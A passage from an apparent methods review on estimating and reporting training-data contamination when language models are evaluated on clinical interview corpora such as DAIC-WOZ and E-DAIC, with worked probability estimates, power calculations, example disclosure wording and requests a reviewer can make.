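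The main result is almost no evidence that the corpus was absent from the training data, because the test also failed on podcast transcripts that the model had probably trained on. If 15 of the podcast transcripts had produced hits, r for public interviews would be around 10%, and zero hits on the corpus would be fairly good evidence that the model had not trained on the full set of transcripts in a similar way. It would be weaker evidence against training on a single leaked copy, since popular podcasts tend to appear on several sites.

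## Measuring how much contamination could have changed the score

If an evaluator cannot exclude inclusion, the next question is whether it could explain the result. For records that a model simply recalls, the effect on the score is:

inflation = share of records leaked × (accuracy on those records − accuracy the model would have had on them anyway)

Suppose 12 of the 189 DAIC-WOZ transcripts leaked with their scores, and the model would have classified 70% of participants correctly without the leak. If it memorized all 12 perfectly, its overall accuracy rises by about 1.9 points (12/189 × 30). If all 189 leaked, the most it could gain is 30 points. The actual gain depends on how well the model memorized the leaked records.

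### The effect of exposure alone

A model may score higher on leaked items because it remembers them or because they happen to be easier. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) separated the two explanations using 2,048 new programming tasks whose answers no model could work out. In each task, the model must pick which of four values an invented register links to a code name, so it can only guess unless it has trained on the register.

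Singh then trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights) for each model and task type, one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. This let Singh compare, on each task, a version of the model that had trained on the answer with one that had not.

| Model and task type | Without exposure | With exposure | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 |
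| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 |

This is good evidence that exposure alone raises scores, but the size of the gain is a poor guide to the effect of a typical leak. Each answer occurred 64 times in an adapter's training data, far more often than a leaked interview probably would. But Singh ran the adapters at reduced scales, between 0.28 and 0.44, which probably made the gains smaller. Singh also cautions that the experiment measures exposure after pretraining, not the effect of a web leak.

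### Copies, model size and further training

The experiment by Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, more closely resembled a web leak. They trained models from scratch on web text and inserted questions from seven benchmarks at random positions, some 4 times and others up to 144 times. They held out 10,000 questions for comparison. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that an influential study had recommended.

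| Model size | Questions not in the training data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added about 6 points to the smallest model's score and about 16 to the largest's. But developers now usually train on far more than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, and the extra text weakens the effect. Twelve copies added 18 points to the smallest model's score when it trained on twice the recommended amount of text, but had no measurable effect when it trained on 15 times the recommended amount.

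Bordt and colleagues also added four copies of benchmark questions partway through the training of OLMo-7B, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain, leaving about 2 points. *Train Once, Answer All* reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, with a gain of about 1 point for 4 copies and 19 points for 144.

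These results suggest that one copy of a corpus in a long pretraining run would usually add very little to the score. But they come from small models, and larger ones learn more from each copy. Later training can also restore a score gain that had disappeared. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) put five copies of two test sets near the start of 25 billion tokens of extra pretraining. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After identical post-training without any test items, the contaminated models scored more than 2 points higher in nearly every case, and 4 points higher in one.

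The error bars in that study leave out variation between training runs, so gaps of this size are uncertain. The post-training also used practice problems of the same kind as the test. A developer is unlikely to train a general model to estimate PHQ-8 scores, so a model that has forgotten an interview might not recover it during post-training.

To apply such results to a particular model, *Excess Separability* proposes training related models on known numbers of copies and fitting a curve to their test results. An evaluator could then estimate how many copies would explain the suspect model's result. This assumes that the curve also holds for the suspect model, which the paper describes as the weakest part of the method.

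### Transcripts without scores

A leaked transcript may do little harm if the PHQ-8 score did not leak with it. The best evidence comes from machine translation, where each test item has a source sentence and a reference translation. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) added one or both of these to the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores word overlap between the model's translation and the reference from 0 to 100.

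Inserting both sides raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points and the smaller model's by about 9. Inserting only one side produced small, inconsistent gains that were about as large on a newer test set the models had not trained on.

Kocyigit and colleagues also inserted the source sentences and translations as separate documents. This still raised scores more than inserting the translations alone, especially for the larger model. A leaked copy of DAIC-WOZ could likewise have the transcripts and scores in separate files. Linking them is probably harder than linking a sentence to its translation, because a score of 14 shares only a participant number with its interview.

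### Semantic duplicates and unseen items

The inflation formula assumes that a leak helps only with the leaked records. Spiesberger and colleagues' work on semantic duplicates shows that this assumption can be wrong. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training text and 1% of its pretraining text, and found semantic duplicates for 76% of the CodeForces items and 100% of the MBPP items.

They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy on the held-out half rose from 66.0% to as much as 87.9%, a gain of 22 points. Fine-tuning on exact copies gave about the same gain. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles didn't improve, although the model scored close to chance there. Duplicates of MBPP tasks added 7 points on unseen tasks, but duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles added nothing and in one version lowered accuracy.

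In a more realistic test, each MuSR item in the chosen half had four duplicates among 10,000 training examples. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse during training. Some of the gain in the first experiment may come from the worked answers, which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote. Answers written by a better model produced larger gains.

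Excluding leaked clinical records from an evaluation may not remove the whole effect of contamination. None of the 56 E-DAIC test participants are in DAIC-WOZ, but a model trained on leaked DAIC-WOZ interviews and their PHQ-8 scores could still do better on those participants by learning how answers to Ellie's questions tend to relate to the scores. Training on synthetic interviews made from the corpus could have the same effect. Nobody has tested this on interviews.

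### What a model can learn from public material

The PHQ-8 questionnaire, Ellie's questions and the published findings about these corpora are public, but they reveal no individual participant's score, so they aren't semantic duplicates of an interview. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts that resembled the test items but were not duplicates, scores did not improve noticeably. This is some evidence that related text alone adds little, although the experiment used puzzles and code rather than interviews.

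*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) does not count general knowledge of a task as contamination. In its experiments with GPT-2 Large, training on other examples of the same task often helped as much as training on the test items. A model may therefore score well on depression interviews because it understands the questionnaire, and that ability should carry over to new patients.

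Familiarity with a particular dataset is less likely to carry over. Silvestri, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge of Public Tabular Datasets in Large Language Models*, asked models to fill in missing values in well-known tables, choosing from five options. On a table of census records, the largest model was right 73% of the time, but only 13% of the time when the researchers replaced the category names with meaningless codes. In a separate test, the models could not reliably identify a real record when it was shown with four altered ones. The researchers conclude that the models remember what the data mean but not the records themselves.

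That conclusion may go too far. In another version of the table, the researchers drew every value independently, so the rest of a record gave no clue to the missing value. The same model still got 57% right, possibly by choosing common values, which may also explain some of its apparent knowledge of the dataset.

The effect of public findings also depends on the measure. If a model's training data included the fact that 86 of the 275 E-DAIC participants are depressed, the model could answer "depressed" at closer to the true rate, which could raise its accuracy. That fact alone could not raise the AUROC, because it doesn't reveal which participants should rank higher.

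### New interviews and altered ones

The most direct check is to collect new interviews after the model's release, using the same script, questionnaire and recruitment, and compare the scores. New participants may still be easier or harder to assess, so the evaluator also needs a reference model that is unlikely to have trained on the old interviews, such as an open model whose training data someone has searched:

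estimated inflation = (old − new for the suspect model) − (old − new for the reference model)

If the suspect model falls from 78% to 70% and the reference model from 72% to 69%, the estimate is 8 − 3 = 5 points.

Altering the old interviews is cheaper. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared models' accuracy on original and reworded benchmark questions, using the same kind of correction. The average effect was 18.7 points for models fine-tuned on the test questions and close to zero (−1.2) for models fine-tuned only on the legitimate training questions.

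The correction matters a great deal because rewording can make questions harder or easier. On HellaSwag, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version because rewording had made the questions harder. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports changes in both directions and warns that sensitivity to wording can look like contamination.

The absence of a drop in score does not rule out contamination either. Xiao and Cheng's comparison missed models that had trained on the reworded questions, although a comparison with newly written questions detected them. In Singh's experiment, the gains remained after rewording in all four cases, at 3.21 to 10.31 points. The reworded tasks kept the code name that the model had learned to link to the answer. A reworded interview that keeps details such as the brother who moved out and the nights in the kitchen could trigger recall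 in the same way, so the evaluator should change those details too.

Xiao and Cheng also found that contamination hardly changed the ranking of 47 public models, probably because it had affected most of them about equally. This finding is less reassuring for the E-DAIC audit, which compared a large language model with a small classifier that the researchers trained, because a leak into the large model's pretraining data would have helped only the large model.

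### Separate scores for flagged items

An evaluator can also score suspicious and unsuspicious items separately. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* for MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 medical questions taken from public datasets. For each question, they collected one answer with randomness switched off and 50 with some randomness. They flagged the question if any of the 50 was nearly identical to the first answer.

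The method flagged 25.2% of the questions for MedGemma-27B, 11.8% for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.4% for GPT-4o. On 200 unflagged questions, the accuracy of MedGemma and Llama fell notably, but their reasoning scores stayed about the same. Medical experts wrote the reference reasoning specially for the benchmark, so the models could not have memorised it from the original datasets.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to contamination, but a model may also give nearly identical answers because a question is easy. Removing easy questions would lower accuracy even if no model had trained on them.

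It is better to flag items without using the model's answers. *HRM-Text* (2026) flagged questions by their overlap with the training data, then checked whether the score on each subset differed from that expected for a random subset of the same size. For a closed model, the evaluator could flag interviews found in a public copy or quoted in a paper. With E-DAIC, they could compare the interviews that are also in DAIC-WOZ with the rest. This comparison would again need a reference model, because a human controlled the interviewer in one group and a computer ran it in the other.

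### Predictions that only memorisation makes

Some behaviour makes sense only if the model is recalling an answer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the scores, but about 100 copies raised them nearly to their maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none.

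Models were also less able to reproduce memorised solutions when the researchers made them choose tokens more randomly. Scores fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated models and about 2 for the others. The drop was largest for long solutions, because one wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of the text. This test would be less useful for a PHQ-8 total, which has only one or two digits.

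For interviews, the evaluator can make other predictions. Take the participant with a score of 14:

- **Reversed answers.** The evaluator rewrites the interview so that the participant sleeps well and enjoys life. A model that relies on the text should give a much lower score, but one that recalls the record may still say 14.
- **Missing evidence.** The evaluator deletes everything about mood, sleep and energy. A model that still gives accurate scores may be recalling them, although small talk can contain real clues.
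- **Topics that never came up.** The PHQ-8 asks about appetite, but the interview may not. Getting the appetite score right unusually often would be suspicious. In EarlyDx, the models' poor results on unstated diagnoses were evidence against memorised labels for the same reason.
- **Errors in the labels.** If the label file contains a known mistake, a model that repeats it has probably trained on the file or something derived from it.

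Each result needs to be compared with the reference model's. A single correct guess about appetite is little evidence of contamination, since each PHQ-8 item has only four possible scores.

### What a small corpus can show

All these checks compare scores, and scores from small groups are imprecise. If a model classifies a proportion p of n participants correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

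margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 71% accuracy with 56 participants, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 56), or about 12 percentage points. When an evaluator compares two separate groups, the uncertainty in both scores affects the comparison.

| Score or comparison at 71% accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| One score, 275 participants | 5 points |
| One score, 56 participants | 12 points |
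| Difference between two groups of 56 | 17 points |
| Difference between 12 leaked interviews and 177 others | 27 points |

If contamination adds 10 points, close to the largest effect in Singh's experiment, a comparison of 56 old and 56 new participants would detect it only about 21% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, each group would need about 320 people, more than E-DAIC has in total. With 56 people in each group, the effect would have to be about 24 points to be detected 80% of the time.

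Tests with altered interviews need fewer participants because each person serves as their own comparison. If rewording changes whether the model is right for 10% of 56 participants, the margin of error is about 8 points instead of 17. Comparing predicted PHQ-8 totals instead of yes-or-no answers can also help, since a shift from 14 to 11 shows up even if both totals are above the cut-off.

An evaluator should report the range of effects that fit the data. Suppose the model classifies 41 of 56 old participants correctly and 39 of 56 new ones. The difference is 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from −13 to 20. The difference is not statistically significant, but the result is compatible with contamination that added 20 points.

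## Weighing the evidence and wording the claim

With a corpus as small as E-DAIC, comparing scores may not settle whether contamination affected the result. The claim a researcher can make then depends mostly on how likely it is that the model trained on the corpus. A rough calculation can estimate that likelihood by combining evidence from the documents, the searches and the tests on the model.

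### An estimate for each route

Suppose a researcher wants to test a closed model on the E-DAIC interviews. In this estimate, "inclusion" means that the training data contained all the original transcripts, word for word. All the inputs are assumptions, chosen to show the method.

| Route | Assumptions | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Public copy | 0.3 that one existed before the training cutoff × 0.3 that a crawler fetched it × 0.5 that it survived filtering | 4.5% |
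| Developer access | The developer obtained the corpus directly and trained on it | 0.5% |
| Prompts | Researchers sent the transcripts to the developer's service, and the developer trained on them | 1% |

If the routes are independent, the chance that none of them brought the transcripts into the training data is 0.955 × 0.995 × 0.99, or about 94.1%. The chance that the transcripts were included is therefore about 5.9%.

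The 0.3 for a public copy is a guess, but a much lower value would be hard to defend for such a popular corpus. Ishikawa and Duke cite a review of language-based depression detection in which 73 of 131 performance estimates used DAIC or a dataset derived from it. UK Biobank's takedown notices show that files leak when many people hold them. The estimate for developer access is only 0.5% because the terms exclude companies. The estimate for prompts is 1% because someone would have had to send the transcripts to this particular developer before the cutoff, under settings that allowed training.

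For an openly posted benchmark, the same method gives 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. This assumes the developer does not try to remove the benchmark, since decontamination could make the last factor much smaller. On these assumptions, controlled access makes inclusion about 12 times less likely.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. The low and high values are guesses too.

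| Input | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public copy existed (0.3) | 0.05 | 2.2% | 1.0 | 16% |
| A crawler fetched it (0.3) | 0.1 | 3.0% | 0.9 | 15% |
| It survived filtering (0.5) | 0.1 | 2.4% | 0.9 | 9.5% |
| Developer access (0.5%) | 0.05% | 5.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Prompts (1%) | 0.1% | 5.1% | 10% | 14% |

The chance that a public copy existed affects the total most, and it is also the input a researcher can do most to refine. Suppose a search that would find an existing copy 80% of the time finds nothing. The chance that a copy existed then falls from 30% to about 8%, and the total falls to 2.7%.

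If the search finds one full copy that was public before the cutoff, the first input becomes 1.0 and the total rises to 16%, nearly three times the original estimate. If Common Crawl's index also lists the file, and the developer uses Common Crawl, the second input becomes 1.0 and the total rises to about 51%, because only the filters could have kept the transcripts out.

### Adding a completion test

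The researcher now asks the model to complete 200 of the 275 interviews and gets no hits. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

chance of inclusion after zero hits = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

Here p is the probability, estimated before the test, that the corpus was included, and m is the chance that the test misses an included corpus. The formula assumes that a model that never trained on the transcripts would give no hits. With 200 records, m is about 82% if the model reproduces 0.1% of the records it trained on (r = 0.1%), and about 13% if r is 1%.

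Among 10,000 models that each have the same 5.9% chance of having trained on the transcripts, about 593 would have trained on them and 9,407 would not. If r is 0.1%, the test misses 485 of the 593, so 9,892 models give zero hits, and 485 of those, or 4.9%, trained on the transcripts. If r is 1%, the test misses only 79, and the chance that a model with zero hits trained on the transcripts falls to 0.8%.

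| Situation | Before the test | Zero hits, r = 0.1% | Zero hits, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful search found no copy | 2.7% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Nobody has searched | 5.9% | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| One full public copy found | 16% | 14% | 2.5% |
| The copy is also in a crawl index | 51% | 46% | 12% |
| Openly posted benchmark | 72% | 68% | 26% |

The 0.1% column is safer to use because models in controlled experiments rarely reproduced text that had occurred only once or a few times. The test adds very little in that column, and the researcher would learn more by searching for public copies for a few days.

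A hit would change the estimate far more than a miss. If a long, unpredictable match has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring by luck, even with r at 0.1% a single match raises the probability from 5.9% to more than 99.9%. This is the probability that the model trained on that text from some source, which could be a quotation.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

Nobody has measured any of these inputs, but a reader who sees "5.9%" in a paper may take it for a measurement. The figure depends on multiplying three guesses about public copies, and if each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 2% to 37%.

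The objection is right about the decimal place, but leaving the numbers out doesn't remove the guesses. Someone who calls contamination "unlikely" has also made assumptions about leaks, crawlers and filters, but readers can't see them. If the inputs are stated, a reader who thinks 0.3 is too low can try 0.6 and see how the result changes. The calculation also shows which check to do next. A search of the quality described above that found nothing would narrow the range from 2–37% to about 2–15%.

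A sensible compromise is to use a word in the main text, define it there, and put the inputs and the range in a supplement. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of creativity research, similarly recommends assessing the risk of exposure instead of treating contamination as a yes-or-no test.

### Five cases

In the table below, "improbable" means that the chance of inclusion is below about 10%. This cutoff is a convention, and another author could choose 5%.

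| Case | Exact inclusion | Derivative inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Open training corpus, fully searched, no matches | Ruled out | Open |
| Data created after the developer froze the weights | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Closed model, DAIC-type terms | Improbable | Open |
| Closed model, MIMIC-type circulation | Open | Open, and likely |
| Developer known to have trained on the corpus | Established for the records it used | Open for the other records |

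For an open corpus, "ruled out" assumes that the search covered every training stage and allowed for differences in formatting.

The conclusion is least secure for the DAIC-type case. "Improbable" fits the estimate of 5.9%, but it would no longer fit if somebody found a full public copy. Derivative inclusion cannot be ruled out because the licence allows papers to quote interviews, and a quotation in an open-access article is about as likely to enter training data as a public benchmark is.

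MIMIC circulates more widely, including to companies and commercial AI services. Suppose the chance that it entered a model's training data is 12.5% through a public copy, 10% through developer access and 5% through prompts. The combined chance is then about 25%, which is too high to call contamination improbable.

If a developer has trained on the corpus, an evaluation can still use records held out from training. The records have to be split by patient, as Li and colleagues did when they trained their own model on EarlyDx, with 113,814 admissions for training and 6,975 for testing.

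### Wording for each case

The following statements are invented, but an author could adapt them. For an open corpus:

> We searched the model's complete published training data, including the post-training data, for every transcript sentence of eight or more words, ignoring case and punctuation. We found no matches. This rules out exact inclusion in this model version. We did not search for paraphrases or translations.

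For data created after the weights:

> We recorded all interviews between March and June 2026. The developer published the model's weights in August 2025, and we ran that file without web access. The model cannot have trained on these interviews or on anything derived from them.

For a closed model and a corpus with DAIC-type terms:

> The developer does not publish its training data. The corpus's terms exclude companies and forbid redistribution, and our search on 3 December 2026 found no public copy. We consider exact inclusion improbable (below 10%; see the supplement for our assumptions). Papers have quoted some of the interviews, and we do not know whether the model trained on those quotations or on other derived text.

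For a closed model and a corpus that circulates like MIMIC:

> Many groups hold these records, and some have sent them to commercial models. We do not know whether this model trained on them, so its score may overstate how well it would do on new patients.

For a developer that trained on the corpus:

> The developer reports training on this corpus. We tested the model only on patients outside the corpus's training portion. The model has learned this hospital's writing style, so the result may not carry over to other hospitals.

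If nobody can tell which records the developer used, the authors can't make the last statement. They should instead call the score a result on training data and not use it as evidence about new patients.

### Statements that claim too much

Papers from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in how they assess contamination. A common mistake is to treat restricted access as if it protected every copy. *CheXGenBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that generate chest X-rays, calls direct contamination with MIMIC-CXR "highly improbable". Its first reason is that PhysioNet's requirement of a signed agreement keeps web scrapers out. This is true of PhysioNet's own site but not necessarily of copies that users have made.

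The second reason is that general-purpose models do poorly on medical images without further training, and they should do better if they had trained on MIMIC-CXR. But a model that saw the images briefly among billions of others might also do poorly, so the result would probably be much the same either way. The benchmark paper concludes that the two reasons together strongly suggest "an absence of direct data contamination", but an accurate wording would have been "we have no evidence of direct data contamination".

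In *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations*, Andrei, Giet and colleagues (2026) correctly say that they cannot exclude prior exposure to the exam questions. They play the risk down, partly because the French questions came from a repository with "limited online dissemination". But their methods section states that all the questions were in public online repositories, and one public copy is enough for a question to end up in training data. They also argue that using three sources makes contamination of every set less likely. This is correct, but it doesn't establish whether the score on a particular exam is inflated.

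A true statement can still mislead through its wording. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* describes its dataset as "not publicly accessible in its benchmarked form", but also explains that commercial exam-preparation services reproduce the questions. Readers need both facts because a model can learn a question in any format.

Authors can also read too much into a check they did run. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models* used antibody data published in 2022 to compare a GPT-4 version whose training data ended in September 2021 with two whose data ended in December 2023. If contamination had helped, the later versions should have done better. With 16 examples in the prompt, only one of the later versions differed significantly from the earlier one. With 32, neither did significantly better. The paper concludes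 that contamination was unlikely to have influenced the results.

The comparison is a good idea, but the versions differ in more than their cutoffs. A later version could be worse at the task in general and still have gained from contamination. Testing all three versions on antibody data from before September 2021 would have shown how much they differ when all of them could have been trained on the data.

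Researchers can also overclaim when the training corpus is open. Sui and colleagues call the documents that passed their search a "reliable ground-truth proxy" for unseen history, although their threshold could miss short documents.

Other authors overstate the certainty of inclusion. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, write that public datasets of attacks on language models "almost certainly appear" in the training data of any modern detector built on a foundation model, but they report no search. They are probably right about the best-known datasets, but the estimate of 72% above shows how much certainty drops when crawling and filtering can each fail. They leave the obvious remedy, testing on attacks created after the cutoff, to future work.

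### Statements that claim too little

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) combined eleven open models with different instructions and scoring rules to make 880 "raters", and applied them to the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Two randomly chosen raters with an AUROC of at least 0.70 disagreed on the screening result for 40% of the participants. The paper's discussion lists model size and the lack of clinicians' ratings among the limitations, but not pretraining exposure.

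Lin also confirmed the main findings on 86 "new" interviews. They were new to the analysis, but they came from E-DAIC, which researchers already had in 2019, before any of the eleven models existed. A reader could easily take "new" to mean that the interviews were not in the models' training data.

Contamination probably doesn't explain Lin's main finding. Raters that had memorised the PHQ-8 scores should have agreed with one another more, so a leak would have reduced the disagreement. It could still have raised the accuracy of the best raters. Lin could have covered this in two sentences, one saying that the exposure is unknown and one explaining why the main result is unlikely to depend on it.

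*MTDiag* (2026) is a set of simulated diagnostic conversations based on published case reports and MIMIC-IV records. It warns that models have probably trained on some of the case reports, which are free online, but for the MIMIC-IV records it discusses only the rules for storing and sharing the data. A reader may conclude that contamination is a problem only for the case reports.

Li and colleagues' statement on EarlyDx is better. They do not rule out prior exposure for the two proprietary models, and they add that no test of a model's outputs can rule out exposure that changed its behaviour without causing it to reproduce any text. However, they also score MedGemma-4B, and their contamination appendix does not mention that MedGemma's training data included X-ray reports from the same hospital. There is no sign that MedGemma had memorised the answers, since the medical models identified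 only 3% to 6% of the unstated diagnoses.

### Statements that get the scope right

Authors who did not test for contamination can still write an accurate statement about it. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* used 67 cases from textbooks published between 2020 and 2023. It explains that a comparison by date would show nothing, because every textbook is older than all four models, and it states that nobody ran a completion test or membership inference. It therefore does not rule out the possibility that familiarity with the books raised the scores.

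It then gives reasons to think the effect on its conclusions is limited. The most convincing is that the models did worst at interpreting hearing tests, where memorised cases should have helped, and made critical errors in 95 of 268 answers. A weaker reason is that comparisons between models are less sensitive to contamination that affects them all equally. Nobody knows whether the contamination was equal, and if one developer's training data included the textbooks and another's did not, the comparison between their models would be affected most.

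Yim, Muran and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale*, narrowed their claim instead. They had ChatGPT rate 79 psychotherapy transcripts from a published training manual, which also contains the correct ratings. They accept that the models may have trained on the manual. They report only how closely the ratings agreed with the manual's under specified prompts, a claim that holds whether or not the models had trained on it. They say that conclusions about other patients will require transcripts from elsewhere.

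### What a reviewer should ask for

Authors cannot prove that a corpus is absent from a closed model's training data, so a reviewer should not demand that proof. The following requests are reasonable, and most take little time to meet.

1. **The exact model and the dates.** The authors should identify the model version and state when the data was created, when copies first left the original team, and when the developer released the model.
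2. **A separate answer for each form of inclusion.** "We consider contamination unlikely" should become one judgement about exact inclusion and another about derivative inclusion, each with its reason.
3. **The record of the search for public copies.** If nobody searched, the paper should state that.
4. **Where the authors sent the data.** Lin processed every transcript on a local workstation, which also keeps the corpus usable for later studies. Authors who used an online service should report its name, the date and the settings.
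5. **The power of any negative test.** *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* is frank that its completion test has "high precision but unknown recall". The reviewer should ask for the number of records and a positive control.
6. **A comparison model.** *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* advises researchers who use a closed model to test an open-weight one as well. For contamination, open weights are not enough, and the reviewer should ask for a model whose training data someone can search.
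7. **Scores without the suspicious items.** If the authors know that some records leaked or that papers quoted them, they should report the result with and without those records.
8. **The conclusions that depend on the score.** In the E-DAIC audit, the combined classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.723 (an average of the F1 scores for depressed and non-depressed participants). Without the score from gpt-oss-120b it reached 0.621. If contamination had inflated the model's score, the claim to the best result under that test procedure would be in doubt, but the audit's finding that Chinese and Italian systems transfer poorly to other datasets would not, because those systems did not use gpt-oss-120b.

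If the authors cannot answer the first four requests, more tests on the model will probably not help much. The reviewer can ask them to narrow the claim to how well the model reproduces the ratings in this corpus, as Yim and colleagues did.
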